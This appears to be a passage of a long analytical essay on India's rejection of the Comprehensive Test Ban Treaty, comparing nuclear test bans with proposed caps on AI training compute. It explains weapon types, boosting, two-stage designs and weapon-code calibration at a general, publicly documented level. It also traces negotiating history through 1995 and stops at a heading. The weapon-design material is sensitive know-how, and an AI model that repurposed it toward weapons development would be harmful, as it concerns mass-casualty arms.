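# India's rejection of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, and whether limits on AI training would freeze a technological gap in the same way

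## What a nuclear test shows and what an AI training run does

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions. It has not entered into force, partly because India refuses to join. Indian diplomats argued in 1996 that the treaty would stop newcomers while the established nuclear powers went on refining their weapons in laboratories and on computers. Proposals for an international limit on the computing power used to train AI models raise the same question of whether a rule that bans one way of improving a technology restricts those who are behind more than those who are ahead.

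Some supporters of the test ban see its uneven effect as an advantage. According to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017), advanced states can maintain their arsenals without testing, while a less advanced state would struggle to create an entirely new weapon without a test to prove the design.

Horizontal proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to more states, and vertical proliferation is the growth or improvement of existing arsenals. Governments have seen a test ban as a check on both since the first negotiations in the 1950s, as the political scientist Dinshaw Mistry recounts in *India and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1998). The existing arsenals belonged mainly to the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognises as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China.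 How much a ban constrains any state, whether or not it is one of the five, depends on the kind of weapon it wants and on which devices it has already tested.

### Fission, boosted and thermonuclear weapons

A fission bomb gets its energy from splitting the nuclei of uranium or plutonium. Each split releases neutrons, which split more nuclei, and the reaction grows if enough material is close enough together. The designer has to bring the material together fast enough that a good part of it fissions before the bomb blows apart.

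The Hiroshima bomb used the crudest method, firing one piece of enriched uranium into another down a gun barrel. Nobody had exploded such a weapon before August 1945. In *Why wasn't Little Boy tested?*, written for the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the bomb, Carr (2020) explains that the staff had tested every component separately, and that laboratory experiments on chain reactions had already shown that an explosion would follow. The plutonium bomb, which worked by implosion, was more complicated. Conventional explosive squeezed a plutonium core from all sides until it was dense enough for a runaway reaction, and an uneven squeeze could ruin the result. Los Alamos set one off in the New Mexico desert in July 1945, in the Trinity test, before the air force dropped another on Nagasaki. Carr quotes the test's director, Kenneth Bainbridge, as explaining that nobody wanted the first trial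 to take place over enemy territory, where a dud would have given the enemy the plutonium.

Since then, it has become easier to trust a simple fission bomb without testing it. South Africa built six gun-type weapons without a nuclear test and later dismantled them, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002). The report also concluded that so much information had become public that a technically skilled state could reproduce even the Nagasaki bomb with some confidence and no full test. The National Research Council's follow-up report, *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012), found that a country with no test experience and a modest industrial base could "confidently build and deploy" a basic fission weapon if it had the uranium or plutonium. It rated the difficulty of getting that material as at least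 as great a barrier as a test ban.

The main problem with an untested bomb is its size. The Nagasaki weapon weighed 9,000 pounds, about four tonnes, and yielded some 20 kilotons (equal to 20,000 tons of TNT). An aircraft, a ship or a truck can carry that weight, but a Scud, the most common missile with a 300-kilometre range, carries one tonne. The National Academy of Sciences acknowledged that a state might build an implosion weapon of 1,000 to 2,000 pounds without testing it, though with somewhat less confidence. Confidence in an untested weapon drops gradually as the weapon gets lighter and more efficient, so there is no sharp boundary between bombs that need a test and bombs that do not.

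Boosting is the usual way to make a fission weapon lighter for the same yield. The designer puts a small amount of deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, inside the core. The first moments of the fission explosion heat this gas until its nuclei fuse, and the fusion releases a burst of neutrons that splits much more of the plutonium before the core flies apart. Boosting also adds a way for the weapon to fail, because if the fission reaction starts too weakly, the gas does not fuse properly and the weapon delivers a fraction of its intended yield.

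A thermonuclear weapon, or hydrogen bomb, has two stages. The primary is a fission explosive, and its radiation compresses and ignites a separate charge of fusion fuel, the secondary. The United States exploded its first such device in November 1952, with a yield equivalent to 10.4 million tons of TNT, about 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Fact Sheet* (2022) on thermonuclear weapons.

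What a designer learns from a test explosion therefore depends heavily on the type of weapon. For a gun-type bomb, the explosion confirms what calculation and bench experiments have already established. For an implosion bomb, it reveals the yield, which shows whether the compression was good enough. For boosted and two-stage weapons, it provides information that is very hard to get any other way. Engineers can test the explosives, the electronics and the behaviour of the metals separately, but the boost gas burns, and the primary drives the secondary, only when the whole weapon goes off. Each step also depends on the one before it, so a small shortfall in the primary can reduce a very large yield to a fairly small one.

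The National Academy of Sciences concluded that a state that has never tested its primaries at full yield could not rely on a test of one at lower yield. The National Research Council found that newcomers could not be confident in a modern two-stage weapon without test explosions of several kilotons.

The same committee thought that established nuclear powers such as Russia and China would also need several multi-kiloton tests before they could deploy new types of strategic weapon outside the range of designs they had already tested. They could probably make changes within that range without testing. The ban thus leaves each state with the experience it had when its testing stopped, and some states had far more than others. The National Academy of Sciences counted more than 1,000 tests by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union, 215 by France, and 45 each by Britain and China. When India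 refused the treaty in 1996, it had carried out one test, in 1974.

### From full explosion to computer calculation

Weapon designers have several kinds of experiment at their disposal besides the full explosion. The table runs from the most violent to the least.

| Activity | Nuclear energy released | What a designer learns | The CTBT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full test explosion | Tons to megatons of TNT equivalent | Whether the complete weapon works, and its yield | prohibits it |
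| Hydronuclear experiment | At most 2 kg of TNT equivalent by the American definition, 100 kg by the Russian | Mainly whether a weapon is safe in an accident | prohibits it |
| Subcritical experiment | No self-sustaining chain reaction | How plutonium or uranium behaves under shock | permits it |
| Non-nuclear implosion test | None, or no self-sustaining chain reaction | Whether the implosion has the right shape and timing | permits it |
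| Computer calculation | None | A prediction, as good as the data and physics behind it | permits it |

In a hydronuclear experiment, the designer uses a device close to a real weapon but with less fissile material, so that a chain reaction starts and then dies away almost at once. Very little of this material fissions. An energy release equal to two kilograms of TNT corresponds to the fission of 0.12 milligrams of plutonium, one ten-millionth of the 1.2 kilograms that fissioned in the Nagasaki bomb. American laboratories carried out 46 of these experiments between 1958 and 1961, during a pause in full testing, to find out whether certain weapons already in production would stay safe if their explosive went off by accident at a single point. Soviet scientists carried out about 90 and used some of them to measure how uranium and plutonium respond to extreme pressure.

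Opinions differ on the value of such experiments. The National Research Council judged them useful mainly to states with long test experience, and found no significant advantage for any state in tests below one ton. It thought, however, that these tests might help Russia somewhat in maintaining or modernising its stockpile, given its history with the method.

In a subcritical experiment, researchers typically place small plates of plutonium or uranium next to high explosive and record what the shock does to the metal. Some nuclei may split, but the chain reaction cannot sustain itself. The Congressional Research Service reports in *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* that the American government considers these experiments compliant with the treaty for this reason. A non-nuclear implosion test, which specialists call "hydrodynamic" because metal under such pressure flows like a liquid,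 uses the actual shape of a weapon. Researchers avoid a chain reaction either by scaling the device down or by replacing the plutonium with another metal.

Calculation is the cheapest of the five and has changed the most. In 1944, a card-punch calculator available to the bomb's designers did three multiplications a second. The mainframes that American designers used in the 1970s and early 1980s to design much of the present stockpile did ten million operations a second, and an ordinary personal computer did a billion in 2000. The National Academy of Sciences, which gives these figures, added that programs for simpler calculations of this sort, and much of the necessary data, were publicly available by then. But speed alone does not make a prediction trustworthy. Designers check their programs against measurements from real explosions, which a state that has carried out few of them largely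 lacks.

### Where the treaty draws its line

The core of the treaty is Article I, in which each party promises "not to carry out any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other nuclear explosion" (text published by Justice Canada). The last four words cover explosions for civil purposes such as excavation, which China tried for much of the negotiation to keep legal. Each party must also prevent nuclear explosions on territory it controls, and may not help anyone else carry one out.

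The treaty does not define a nuclear explosion. According to the US State Department's analysis, *Article I*, American negotiators decided at the outset that a technical definition was unnecessary and would probably cause problems. The analysis lists examples of what remains legal, including computer modelling, subcritical experiments and laser fusion, in which powerful beams ignite a pellet of fuel a few millimetres across. Laser fusion releases nuclear energy, sometimes very fast, but the US does not count it as an explosion because the energy stays inside a vessel that survives the experiment. The analysis also treats designing, developing and producing nuclear weapons as legal, so the treaty does not stop a member from building a new bomb, only from exploding it.

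Under the zero-yield standard, any experiment that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction counts as an explosion, however small. This rules out hydronuclear experiments but allows subcritical ones. The words "zero yield" do not appear in Article I. The Arms Control Association, an American group that supports the treaty, derives the standard from the negotiating record and from a proposal that President Bill Clinton made in August 1995. The State Department concluded in 2011 that all five nuclear-weapon states had accepted the standard by the end of the talks.

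Doubts about Russian practice have persisted, partly because Russia defines a hydronuclear experiment more loosely and partly because nobody outside a test site can settle the question. Distant instruments would probably not detect a hydronuclear experiment in a strong enough steel vessel. The Arms Control Association (2025) was still asking the five powers to hold technical talks on possible very small explosions at their former test sites.

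### Training runs and training caps

An AI model of the kind now in general use is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers from data. A language model's parameters start out more or less random. A program feeds in a stretch of text, the model predicts the next word or fragment of a word (a token), and the program shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After trillions of tokens, the model can write prose and computer code.

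Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations in such a run, and engineers count it in floating-point operations, or FLOP. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

since each token costs about two operations per parameter to compute the guess and about four more to work out the correction. Llama 3.1 405B, which the American company Meta released in July 2024, makes a convenient example because Meta published the figures. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The run occupied up to 16,000 of the most advanced chips then on sale for more than two months.

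Developers can also make a system more capable through post-training and inference compute. Post-training is further training of an existing model, often by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's attempts at a task and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses to produce answers. A model uses roughly two operations per parameter for each token, so a 10,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B, most of it intermediate reasoning, would take about 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. The model's original training run took as much compute as nearly five billion answers of that length. Many models answer hard problems better when they use more inference compute to reason for longer.

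Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of compute. If a better training method halves the operations needed to reach a certain level of performance, efficiency has doubled, even though the chips are the same. Distillation means training one model, the "student", on the outputs of a stronger one. The student's developer gets some of the benefit of the stronger model's training without repeating all of it. That developer may be a leader making a cheaper version of its own product, or a follower (a state or company that is behind) learning from a rival's model.

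A training cap would forbid training runs above a stated amount of compute. Treaty proposals published since 2023 set different amounts. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP, for example, would have ruled out Llama 3.1 405B, which used almost four times as much. It would have allowed the 70-billion-parameter model that Meta released alongside it, which took an estimated 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A cap this simple would not limit inference compute or research into better algorithms, and it would cover a distillation run only if that run itself exceeded the threshold.

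Whether a limit would cover post-training is less clear, because that depends on what the drafters count as one run. They could add all later training of a model to the original total, or start a new count each time. If they started a new count, a developer could stop just short of the limit, save the parameters, and resume the next day as a new run.

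## 1954 to 1995: India backs a test ban while partial limits fall short

### Nehru's standstill proposal

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific, exposing the crew of a Japanese fishing boat to radiation. On 2 April India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a "standstill agreement" under which the powers concerned would stop such explosions at once. According to Mistry, Nehru's speech was the first in a series of appeals to end testing, which also came from churches, scientists and several other governments.

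Most of the speech, which the House of the People's *Parliamentary Debates* (1954) reproduce in full, is about the danger of nuclear weapons. Nehru told the members that one bomb might kill millions, and that even scientists could not say how far its effects would spread or how long they would last. He complained that Asia and its peoples seemed "always nearer these occurrences and experiments". The standstill was a stopgap while the United Nations discussed abolishing nuclear weapons. Nehru wanted the explosions to stop even if an end to production and stockpiling had to wait for "more substantial agreements". So in 1954 India was willing to accept a test ban before disarmament.

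India sent the proposal to New York six days after the speech. The UN's *Fourth Report of the Disarmament Commission* (1954) includes it as an annex. Meanwhile, the commission had voted ten to one against a Soviet motion to give India, China and Czechoslovakia seats on the subcommittee where the main powers were to negotiate.

In March 1955, Britain's Foreign Secretary, Anthony Eden, told the House of Commons that he doubted the Indian plan would be complete. Countries that had already exploded hydrogen bombs could keep adding to their stockpiles, he said, and tests of other nuclear weapons could continue (Hansard, 1955). Only the United States and the Soviet Union had exploded hydrogen bombs by then. Britain had announced a month earlier that it would build one but had not yet tested it. Britain was therefore behind when it objected to India's test ban, and its grounds were close to those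 India would use in 1996.

### The treaty of 1963 and the move underground

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain began talks on a full test ban in 1958 and stopped testing from that November until September 1961. The talks failed over inspection. The United States first wanted about twenty visits a year to suspicious sites and came down to seven, but the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would not go above three. The three governments settled for banning the tests they could detect without visits. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of August 1963 outlawed nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but left underground explosions legal. India joined the treaty, but France and China stayed out, with France testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980.

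The yearly counts below come from *Estimated number of nuclear explosions, 1945–2006*, a tally that draws on Swedish defence research data.

| Year | US, USSR and Britain: in the air or under water | US, USSR and Britain: underground | France and China: all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1955 | 23 | 1 | 0 |
| 1956 | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| 1957 | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| 1958 | 101 | 15 | 0 |
| 1959 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1960 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
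| 1961 | 58 | 11 | 2 |
| 1962 | 117 | 60 | 1 |
| 1963 | 4 | 43 | 3 |
| 1964 | 0 | 56 | 4 |
| 1965 | 0 | 53 | 5 |
| 1966 | 0 | 66 | 10 |
| 1967 | 0 | 59 | 5 |
| 1968 | 0 | 73 | 6 |
| 1969 | 0 | 65 | 2 |
| 1970 | 0 | 55 | 9 |
| 1971 | 0 | 47 | 6 |

The three signatories carried out 474 tests in each of the eight-year periods before and after 1963. The exact match is a coincidence, since the earlier period includes both a long pause and a rush of tests in 1962. But underground tests rose from 92 to 474, so the signatories replaced the tests they gave up with underground ones.

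The treaty did a good deal to address Nehru's fears of 1954. Some underground explosions leaked, but the United Nations notes that a fully contained one releases negligible fallout. The treaty changed much less for weapon designers, because they can learn about as much from an underground test as from one on a tower. Arundhati Ghose, who led the Indian delegation in the final test-ban talks of 1996, recalls that India had joined the treaty believing it was a first step towards reversing the arms race. Ghose writes in *Negotiating the CTBT* that the growth of underground testing disappointed that hope and influenced "to an extent" India's later view of the CTBT and of partial measures generally.

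The next limit, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of July 1974, was even looser. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to keep underground tests below 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which still allowed the multi-kiloton tests that advanced weapons require. The two countries conducted 43 tests in 1974 and 50 in 1978.

### India's objections to the Non-Proliferation Treaty

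China exploded its first nuclear device in October 1964, two years after defeating India in a border war. By then India was pressing for a treaty that would both stop the spread of nuclear weapons and restrict the countries that already had them. In June 1967 its delegate V. C. Trivedi told the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee (ENDC) in Geneva that preventing further proliferation meant ending the production of weapons material in all countries. He denied that India was asking for compensation and pointed out that a British minister had taken the same view of how to prevent proliferation in 1956.

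The treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union drafted did not do this. It required all members except the five nuclear-weapon states to renounce nuclear weapons and accept inspections. In Article VI, the five promised to pursue "effective measures" to end the arms race and to disarm, but set no date. On 14 May 1968, India's ambassador Azim Husain objected at the UN that the treaty put no curb on the five states' weapons programmes, created no legal duty to end the arms race soon, confirmed their superior status and applied inspections only to everyone else. India called the disarmament clause an "imperfect obligation with no sanction behind it", according to IDSA's *NPT@50*, an archival study from a defence think tank in New Delhi. On 12 June the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, including India's.

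In private, Husain had been less sure of the case. In *NPT and Security Assurances*, a top-secret note to Prime Minister Indira Gandhi dated 11 April 1968, Husain (1968) conceded that most countries thought a curb on existing arsenals belonged in a different treaty. Even the draft's fiercest opponents, Romania and Brazil, had proposed no amendment to add one. Husain advised that India could keep using the argument to justify its refusal, but should be aware that its posture was "purely tactical" and that it "does not carry much conviction".

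Nine days later Gandhi's secretary, P. N. Haksar, drafted a telegram to the delegation. In *Instructions to India's Representative to UN on Non-Proliferation Treaty* (Haksar, 1968), he told the diplomats to lay "special emphasis" on existing arsenals. If other countries proposed stronger disarmament clauses, India should vote for them and then explain that they did not go far enough. Haksar thought it "safe to predict" that any such clauses would fall short.

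IDSA concludes from these papers that India used idealistic language to cover a decision it had already made in its own interest, which included being able to build a bomb later. The papers support this conclusion about the voting instructions, but they are less clear about whether Indian officials believed the argument. Haksar, writing in secret and with no foreign audience to impress, insisted that the refusal was "not simply a matter of our keeping the so-called options open" and that the arms race "must be halted first by those who are feverishly engaged in it". He also gave a security reason, that China was hostile to India and would not join the treaty. India was right that the treaty left the five nuclear powers free to enlarge and improve their arsenals, even if it made the argument for tactical reasons.

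### The explosion of 1974 and the dated plans

India also objected that the treaty would stop other countries from using nuclear explosions for civil engineering. Husain had told Gandhi that India's distinction between peaceful and military explosions was "scientifically untenable". India still relied on it on 18 May 1974, when it exploded its first nuclear device underground and described the explosion as a study for mining and earth-moving. This broke neither the 1963 treaty, which allowed underground tests, nor the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which India had not signed. In 1997 a leading Indian nuclear scientist said the "peaceful" label had come from the political side.

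Walker (1996), in *India's Nuclear Labyrinth*, traces the policy behind the test to a series of shocks: the lost war of 1962, the Chinese bomb, and wars with Pakistan in 1965 and 1971. During the 1971 war, the United States sent the aircraft carrier *Enterprise* into the Bay of Bengal. India responded by developing the ability to build nuclear weapons without deploying any, which kept the cost down and let its diplomats go on calling for disarmament. It did not test again until 1998.

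In June 1978 Prime Minister Morarji Desai proposed to the General Assembly a test ban, an immediate freeze on nuclear weapons under international inspection, and a programme to reduce stockpiles over no more than ten years, with the aim of eliminating them. He also wanted a declaration outlawing the military use of nuclear technology, "including research in weapon technology". India had therefore raised laboratory work long before it became a sticking point in the CTBT talks, though separately from the test ban.

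In 1985 India and five other states without nuclear weapons offered to host monitoring equipment, so that neither superpower could use verification as a reason to refuse a ban. The most detailed Indian proposal was Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi's Action Plan of 1988. IDSA's *CTBT at 20* (2016) gives its timetable as 22 years, which would have eliminated nuclear weapons by about 2010. The nuclear-weapon states were to stop producing weapons and the material for them, and all states were to conclude a test ban and a convention against the use of nuclear weapons. In return, states without the weapons would not acquire them. The test ban belonged to the plan's opening stage, so India was again willing to have a ban before disarmament, though it expected the nuclear powers to have agreed to the later stages.

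### India's position in 1993 and 1994

The end of the Cold War made a test ban realistic. On 16 December 1993 the General Assembly called for one by consensus for the first time, in a resolution that India co-sponsored with the United States and more than a hundred other countries. Negotiations opened in January 1994 at the Conference on Disarmament, a standing forum in Geneva.

India's early demands there were firm but narrow. It wanted a permanent ban, while the United States was asking for a right to leave after ten years. India also wanted zero yield, meaning a ban on nuclear explosions of any size. In September 1994 Ambassador Satish Chandra told the conference that there should be "no exceptions" under any circumstances. At the time, Britain and France wanted an exception for occasional safety tests, China wanted one for peaceful explosions, and Russia wanted one for explosions of up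 to ten tons.

Indian diplomats did not ask for a ban on subcritical experiments, although Indonesia, Iran and Nigeria did. In July 1993 India had called for an "effective and verifiable" treaty, and outsiders could hardly verify a ban on subcritical experiments without constant observation inside weapons laboratories. Mistry takes the wording as a sign that India would not demand such a ban, but warns against reading too much into a standard arms control phrase.

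India also did not make disarmament a condition of joining. In June 1994 it placed the test ban in the first stage of the Rajiv Gandhi plan and acknowledged that the nuclear powers had already made some of the reductions in the plan. It called complete disarmament "a complex issue" and, until it was achieved, asked for legally binding promises that no nuclear power would attack a state that had no nuclear weapons.

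India apparently expected to sign. In September 1994 it proposed that the treaty take effect once a "reasonable and representative group" of countries had ratified it, including those "key" to its success. India was plainly one of the key countries, but the proposal did not name it, so India remained free to stay out.

The conference's agenda in 1994 covered duration, yield and verification, and India, like other delegations, did not want to endanger the talks by raising harder subjects. Its silence on subcritical experiments therefore does not prove that it was content to leave them legal for good. Still, India was supporting a ban that, in Walker's judgement, would have made little difference to its ability to deter Pakistan but would have obstructed development of the smaller warheads and hydrogen bombs it might one day want against China.

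### The extension of May 1995

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had come into force in 1970 for an initial 25 years, so its members had to hold a conference in 1995 to decide how long to extend it. The nuclear-weapon states wanted an indefinite extension, which gave the other members some bargaining power. In January 1995, shortly before the conference, the United States dropped its demand for an option to leave the test ban after ten years. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it had no vote. Prime Minister P. V. Narasimha Rao considered sending observers but gave up the idea after officials and members of parliament opposed it.

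On 11 May the conference extended the treaty indefinitely, without a vote. It did not act on an Indonesian proposal to renew the treaty for 25 years at a time, or on a Mexican one that tied indefinite extension to stronger language on disarmament. In exchange for the extension, the nuclear-weapon states accepted a set of "principles and objectives" that bound them politically but not legally. These called for a test ban no later than 1996 and early agreement to stop producing weapons material. They also called for "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce nuclear weapons, with their elimination as the "ultimate goal", but set no date for eliminating them.

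Indian officials had not wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty to collapse, and many privately favoured extending it, but not indefinitely and unconditionally. An indefinite extension meant that the nuclear-weapon states would never again need the other members' consent to keep the treaty in force. In October 1995 Rao complained that they had secured the extension "without even obtaining an expression of intent" to abolish nuclear weapons eventually. He overstated the case, since the principles did name elimination as the goal. But there was no deadline, which India had been seeking since 1978, and his complaint is easier to defend on that point.

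The test ban was the next major nuclear treaty due, and the nuclear-weapon states had promised to finish it within about eighteen months. India's diplomats began to seek a treaty that included the commitment to disarm that the conference had not produced, and later a ban on laboratory work as well. China exploded another nuclear device on 15 May, four days after the extension.

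## 1992 to 1996: how the nuclear-weapon states prepared to do without tests

When the General Assembly called for a test ban in December 1993, four of the five nuclear-weapon states had already suspended testing. China kept testing until 29 July 1996, eight weeks before the treaty opened for signature.

All five nuclear-weapon states had political reasons to want a ban. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009), a history of the talks by a researcher who followed them in Geneva, gives four: to cap the nuclear programmes of India and Pakistan, to draw those two and Israel into arms control, to put another barrier in the way of newcomers, and to secure the indefinite extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. All four concern weapons that other countries had or might acquire. Britain told the conference that it would consider the treaty a success if it placed "a substantial obstacle" in the path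 of anyone developing nuclear weapons.

But the five also had to be confident that their weapons would keep working without tests, and some had much more experience than others.

| Country | First test | Last test before the treaty | Total | Largest explosion it wanted to keep legal in 1994 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | July 1945 | September 1992 | 1,030 | 1.8 kilograms |
| Soviet Union, then Russia | August 1949 | October 1990 | 715 | 10 tons |
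| France | February 1960 | January 1996 | 210 | 100 to 300 tons |
| Britain | October 1952 | November 1991 | 45 | about 45 kilograms |
| China | October 1964 | July 1996 | 45 | perhaps 500 tons |
| India | May 1974 | May 1974 | 1 | none |

The American, Soviet and Chinese totals are from *China Has the Most to Gain from New Nuclear Tests* (Kulacki, 2025), and the British total is from the National Academy of Sciences. France carried out 210 tests, 17 in Algeria and 193 in Polynesia, slightly fewer than the academy's figure of 215. The last column excludes the exceptions that some of the five states wanted for safety tests or civil explosions. Its figures come from what Johnson learned about the five states' private talks. The Chinese figure is the least certain, because China declined to name one.

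Countries that had conducted fewer tests wanted the treaty to allow larger explosions. Britain was the exception, probably because it had tested in Nevada since 1962 and worked closely with the American laboratories.

### The American moratorium

Congress stopped American testing against the wishes of President George H. W. Bush. After France announced a moratorium in April 1992, Senator Mark Hatfield recruited 53 co-sponsors for an American one. He attached it to a bill that paid for energy and water projects, some of them in states that Bush hoped to win in November. The Senate passed the measure 55 to 40 and the House 224 to 151. Bush signed the bill, though he still opposed a test ban.

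The law halted testing for nine months and then allowed up to 15 more tests before 30 September 1996, three of them British. It also required the government to have a plan for installing any improvement that a safety or reliability test was meant to prove. Deciding to test therefore committed the government to refitting warheads, which made testing much more expensive.

Bill Clinton became president in January 1993, and several of his officials wanted to use the 15 tests. The energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, whose department ran the weapons laboratories, asked for time to hear both sides. Most of the laboratory officials who briefed her wanted more tests, while outside scientists such as Frank von Hippel saw no need for them. She decided that the existing weapons were safe and reliable enough without more tests, and in July 1993 Clinton extended the moratorium.

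The laboratories now needed another way to vouch for the weapons. Late in 1993 Clinton ordered a programme called Science Based Stockpile Stewardship, which began in 1994. According to Johnson, the programme was also meant to persuade the laboratories to give up testing, and it partly succeeded. By 1995 some of their scientists still wanted explosive tests, but others had a stake in the new programme's well-funded projects.

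### How designers build and check a weapon code

Under stockpile stewardship, engineers take sample warheads apart, look for signs of ageing and replace worn parts. To judge whether the weapon would still work, they rely heavily on a weapon code, a computer program that simulates the explosion.

A code divides the weapon into small cells and simulates it in very short time steps. At each step it calculates the pressure in every cell, how the material moves in response, how many nuclei split or fuse, and how radiation carries the energy away. Each calculation needs a physics model, such as an "equation of state" that gives the pressure of plutonium at a given density and temperature.

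Small errors in the models can grow quickly. A chain reaction that starts from a single neutron takes about eighty doublings to split a kilogram of plutonium. If a code sets the growth rate 1% too high, it adds 0.8 of a doubling over that time and ends up with about 1.7 times the correct number of neutrons.

Some processes are too small or too poorly understood to calculate from basic physics. For instance, metal from the core can mix with the boost gas in swirls much finer than the code's grid cells. Designers model such a process with a simplified formula containing an adjustable number, which they calibrate by choosing the value that makes the code reproduce the measured result of an old test.

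Calibration needs many tests. Suppose a code has five adjustable numbers and its designers have one measured yield. Many combinations of the five will reproduce that yield but predict different results for a new weapon, so the match proves very little. With results from hundreds of tests, the designers can rule out most of the wrong combinations. They can also calibrate the code on some of the tests and check whether it predicts the rest.

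Laboratory experiments can then improve individual models. For example, data from a subcritical experiment may let designers replace a fitted number with a measured one. Powerful lasers heat tiny samples until they resemble matter inside an exploding weapon, which helps designers check their models of radiation and fusion. In November 1995 the Department of Energy announced a series of subcritical experiments in Nevada, to start the following June.

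Designers still depend on the archive of full tests to check how the stages of a weapon work together. Notes from 1993 on China's position, kept by the Federation of American Scientists, record the view that laser fusion results cannot be turned into weapons without nuclear tests.

India could not have copied this method in 1996. It had capable physicists but measurements from only one explosion, the 1974 test of a simple fission bomb with no boost gas and no second stage. Indian designers could calibrate a computer code for similar weapons, but they had no test data of their own to check a model of boosting or of how a primary ignites a secondary. The states that had such data kept it secret.

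### The JASON study

By early 1995 American officials disagreed about whether the treaty should allow small explosions. The Pentagon and some White House and State Department officials wanted a limit of 500 tons. O'Leary asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government, whether explosions of this size would help maintain the stockpile.

In August 1995, Drell, Cornwall and colleagues reported in *Nuclear Testing* that the United States could have high confidence in the weapons it planned to keep. They based this on fifty years of experience and more than 1,000 tests, including about 150 of modern weapon types in the previous twenty years. Their view of further experiments depended on the yield.

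| Nuclear yield | What the experiment could show | Value to the United States, according to JASON |
|---|---|---|
| None (subcritical) | How weapon materials behave | Useful, and the treaty should allow it |
| Up to 4 pounds (1.8 kg) | Whether a weapon is safe if its explosive goes off at one point | No present or expected need |
| Up to 100 tons | Part of the fission process before boosting | Limited, and possibly misleading |
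| About 500 tons | Whether the boost gas ignites and begins to burn | Some, if the tests never stop |
| Above about 10 kilotons | Whether the primary reaches full yield and ignites the secondary | Needed only if a very serious fault appeared |

The Pentagon's strongest case was for allowing tests of 500 tons. If the laboratories rebuilt an ageing primary, they could fire it at reduced yield, see whether the boost gas ignited, and estimate how the primary would perform at full yield. But they would have to repeat the test after each rebuild. Drell and colleagues pointed out that a few years of such tests would therefore do little for weapons that had to last for decades, and that a permanent right to conduct them would turn the ban on tests into a limit on their size.

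The group preferred to enlarge each weapon's "performance margin", the gap between the lowest yield designers expect from the primary and the lowest yield the weapon needs. The laboratories could do this fairly simply, for example by replacing the boost gas more often. The group also reviewed the faults that had required nuclear tests in the past and blamed most of them on incomplete design work, due partly to the weaker computers and more limited knowledge of the time.

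These findings apply to a country that had a large archive and, as the group assumed, was not designing new weapons. Small explosions could be much more useful to a designer who was still learning. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, calculated that explosions of 100 to 200 tons would let a state study fusion in new boosted designs. So a low limit would have helped less experienced states more than it helped the United States.

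The report came out sooner than planned. During a Senate debate on 4 August, a senator who wanted $50 million for hydronuclear experiments read out a passage from it. The passage was out of context, according to the Federation of American Scientists, and the Department of Energy released the whole summary the same day. The Senate still voted 56 to 44 to fund low-yield tests, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Will America Remain a Nuclear Power?*, which attacks Clinton's policy. The vote was a bad sign for Clinton, who would need 67 senators to ratify a treaty.

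### The zero-yield decision

On 11 August 1995 Clinton announced that the United States would seek a zero-yield treaty, which would ban nuclear explosions of any size. The Independent reported that he had overruled the Pentagon's request to allow 500-ton explosions. His administration had also received tens of thousands of letters opposing a treaty that allowed explosions below a set yield, and France had accepted a complete ban the day before.

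Clinton gave his reasons more frankly in a letter to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, now declassified in the Clinton Presidential Library's *CTB, October-December 1995* (2026). If only the five nuclear-weapon states could conduct the ten-ton explosions Russia wanted, Clinton wrote, other countries would call the treaty discriminatory and refuse to sign. If everyone could, states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty might use them to make "advances in their nuclear weapons programs". The main such states were India, Pakistan and Israel. So Clinton chose zero yield partly to keep India from learning from small explosions, as Indian diplomats suspected, although India itself had been asking for zero yield since 1994.

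According to the letter, other governments had objected to the earlier American proposal of a four-pound limit because they thought it would give the United States an advantage. Clinton disagreed but dropped the proposal.

He attached six conditions to the decision, which a State Department fact sheet, International Information Programs' *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Safeguards*, sets out. The United States would

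- run the stewardship programme, including a broad range of experiments;
- maintain modern weapons laboratories and programmes in "theoretical and exploratory nuclear technology";
- stay able to resume testing;
- improve its means of monitoring the treaty;
- gather intelligence on other countries' nuclear programmes; and
- consider withdrawing if it could no longer certify an essential type of weapon.

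The second condition covers more than maintaining old warheads, since it refers to "continued progress in nuclear technology". JASON had assumed that the United States would design no new weapons, but the safeguards do not mention such a limit.

Officials would certify the stockpile every year under a new procedure. Clinton (1995), in *Statement on Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban Negotiations*, said the programme would need steady support from both parties in Congress "over the next decade and beyond", but did not name a sum. The safeguards helped him win over the laboratories and the Pentagon, so the decision that ruled out small explosions also secured a long-term commitment to the work that would replace them.

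### France, Britain and Russia

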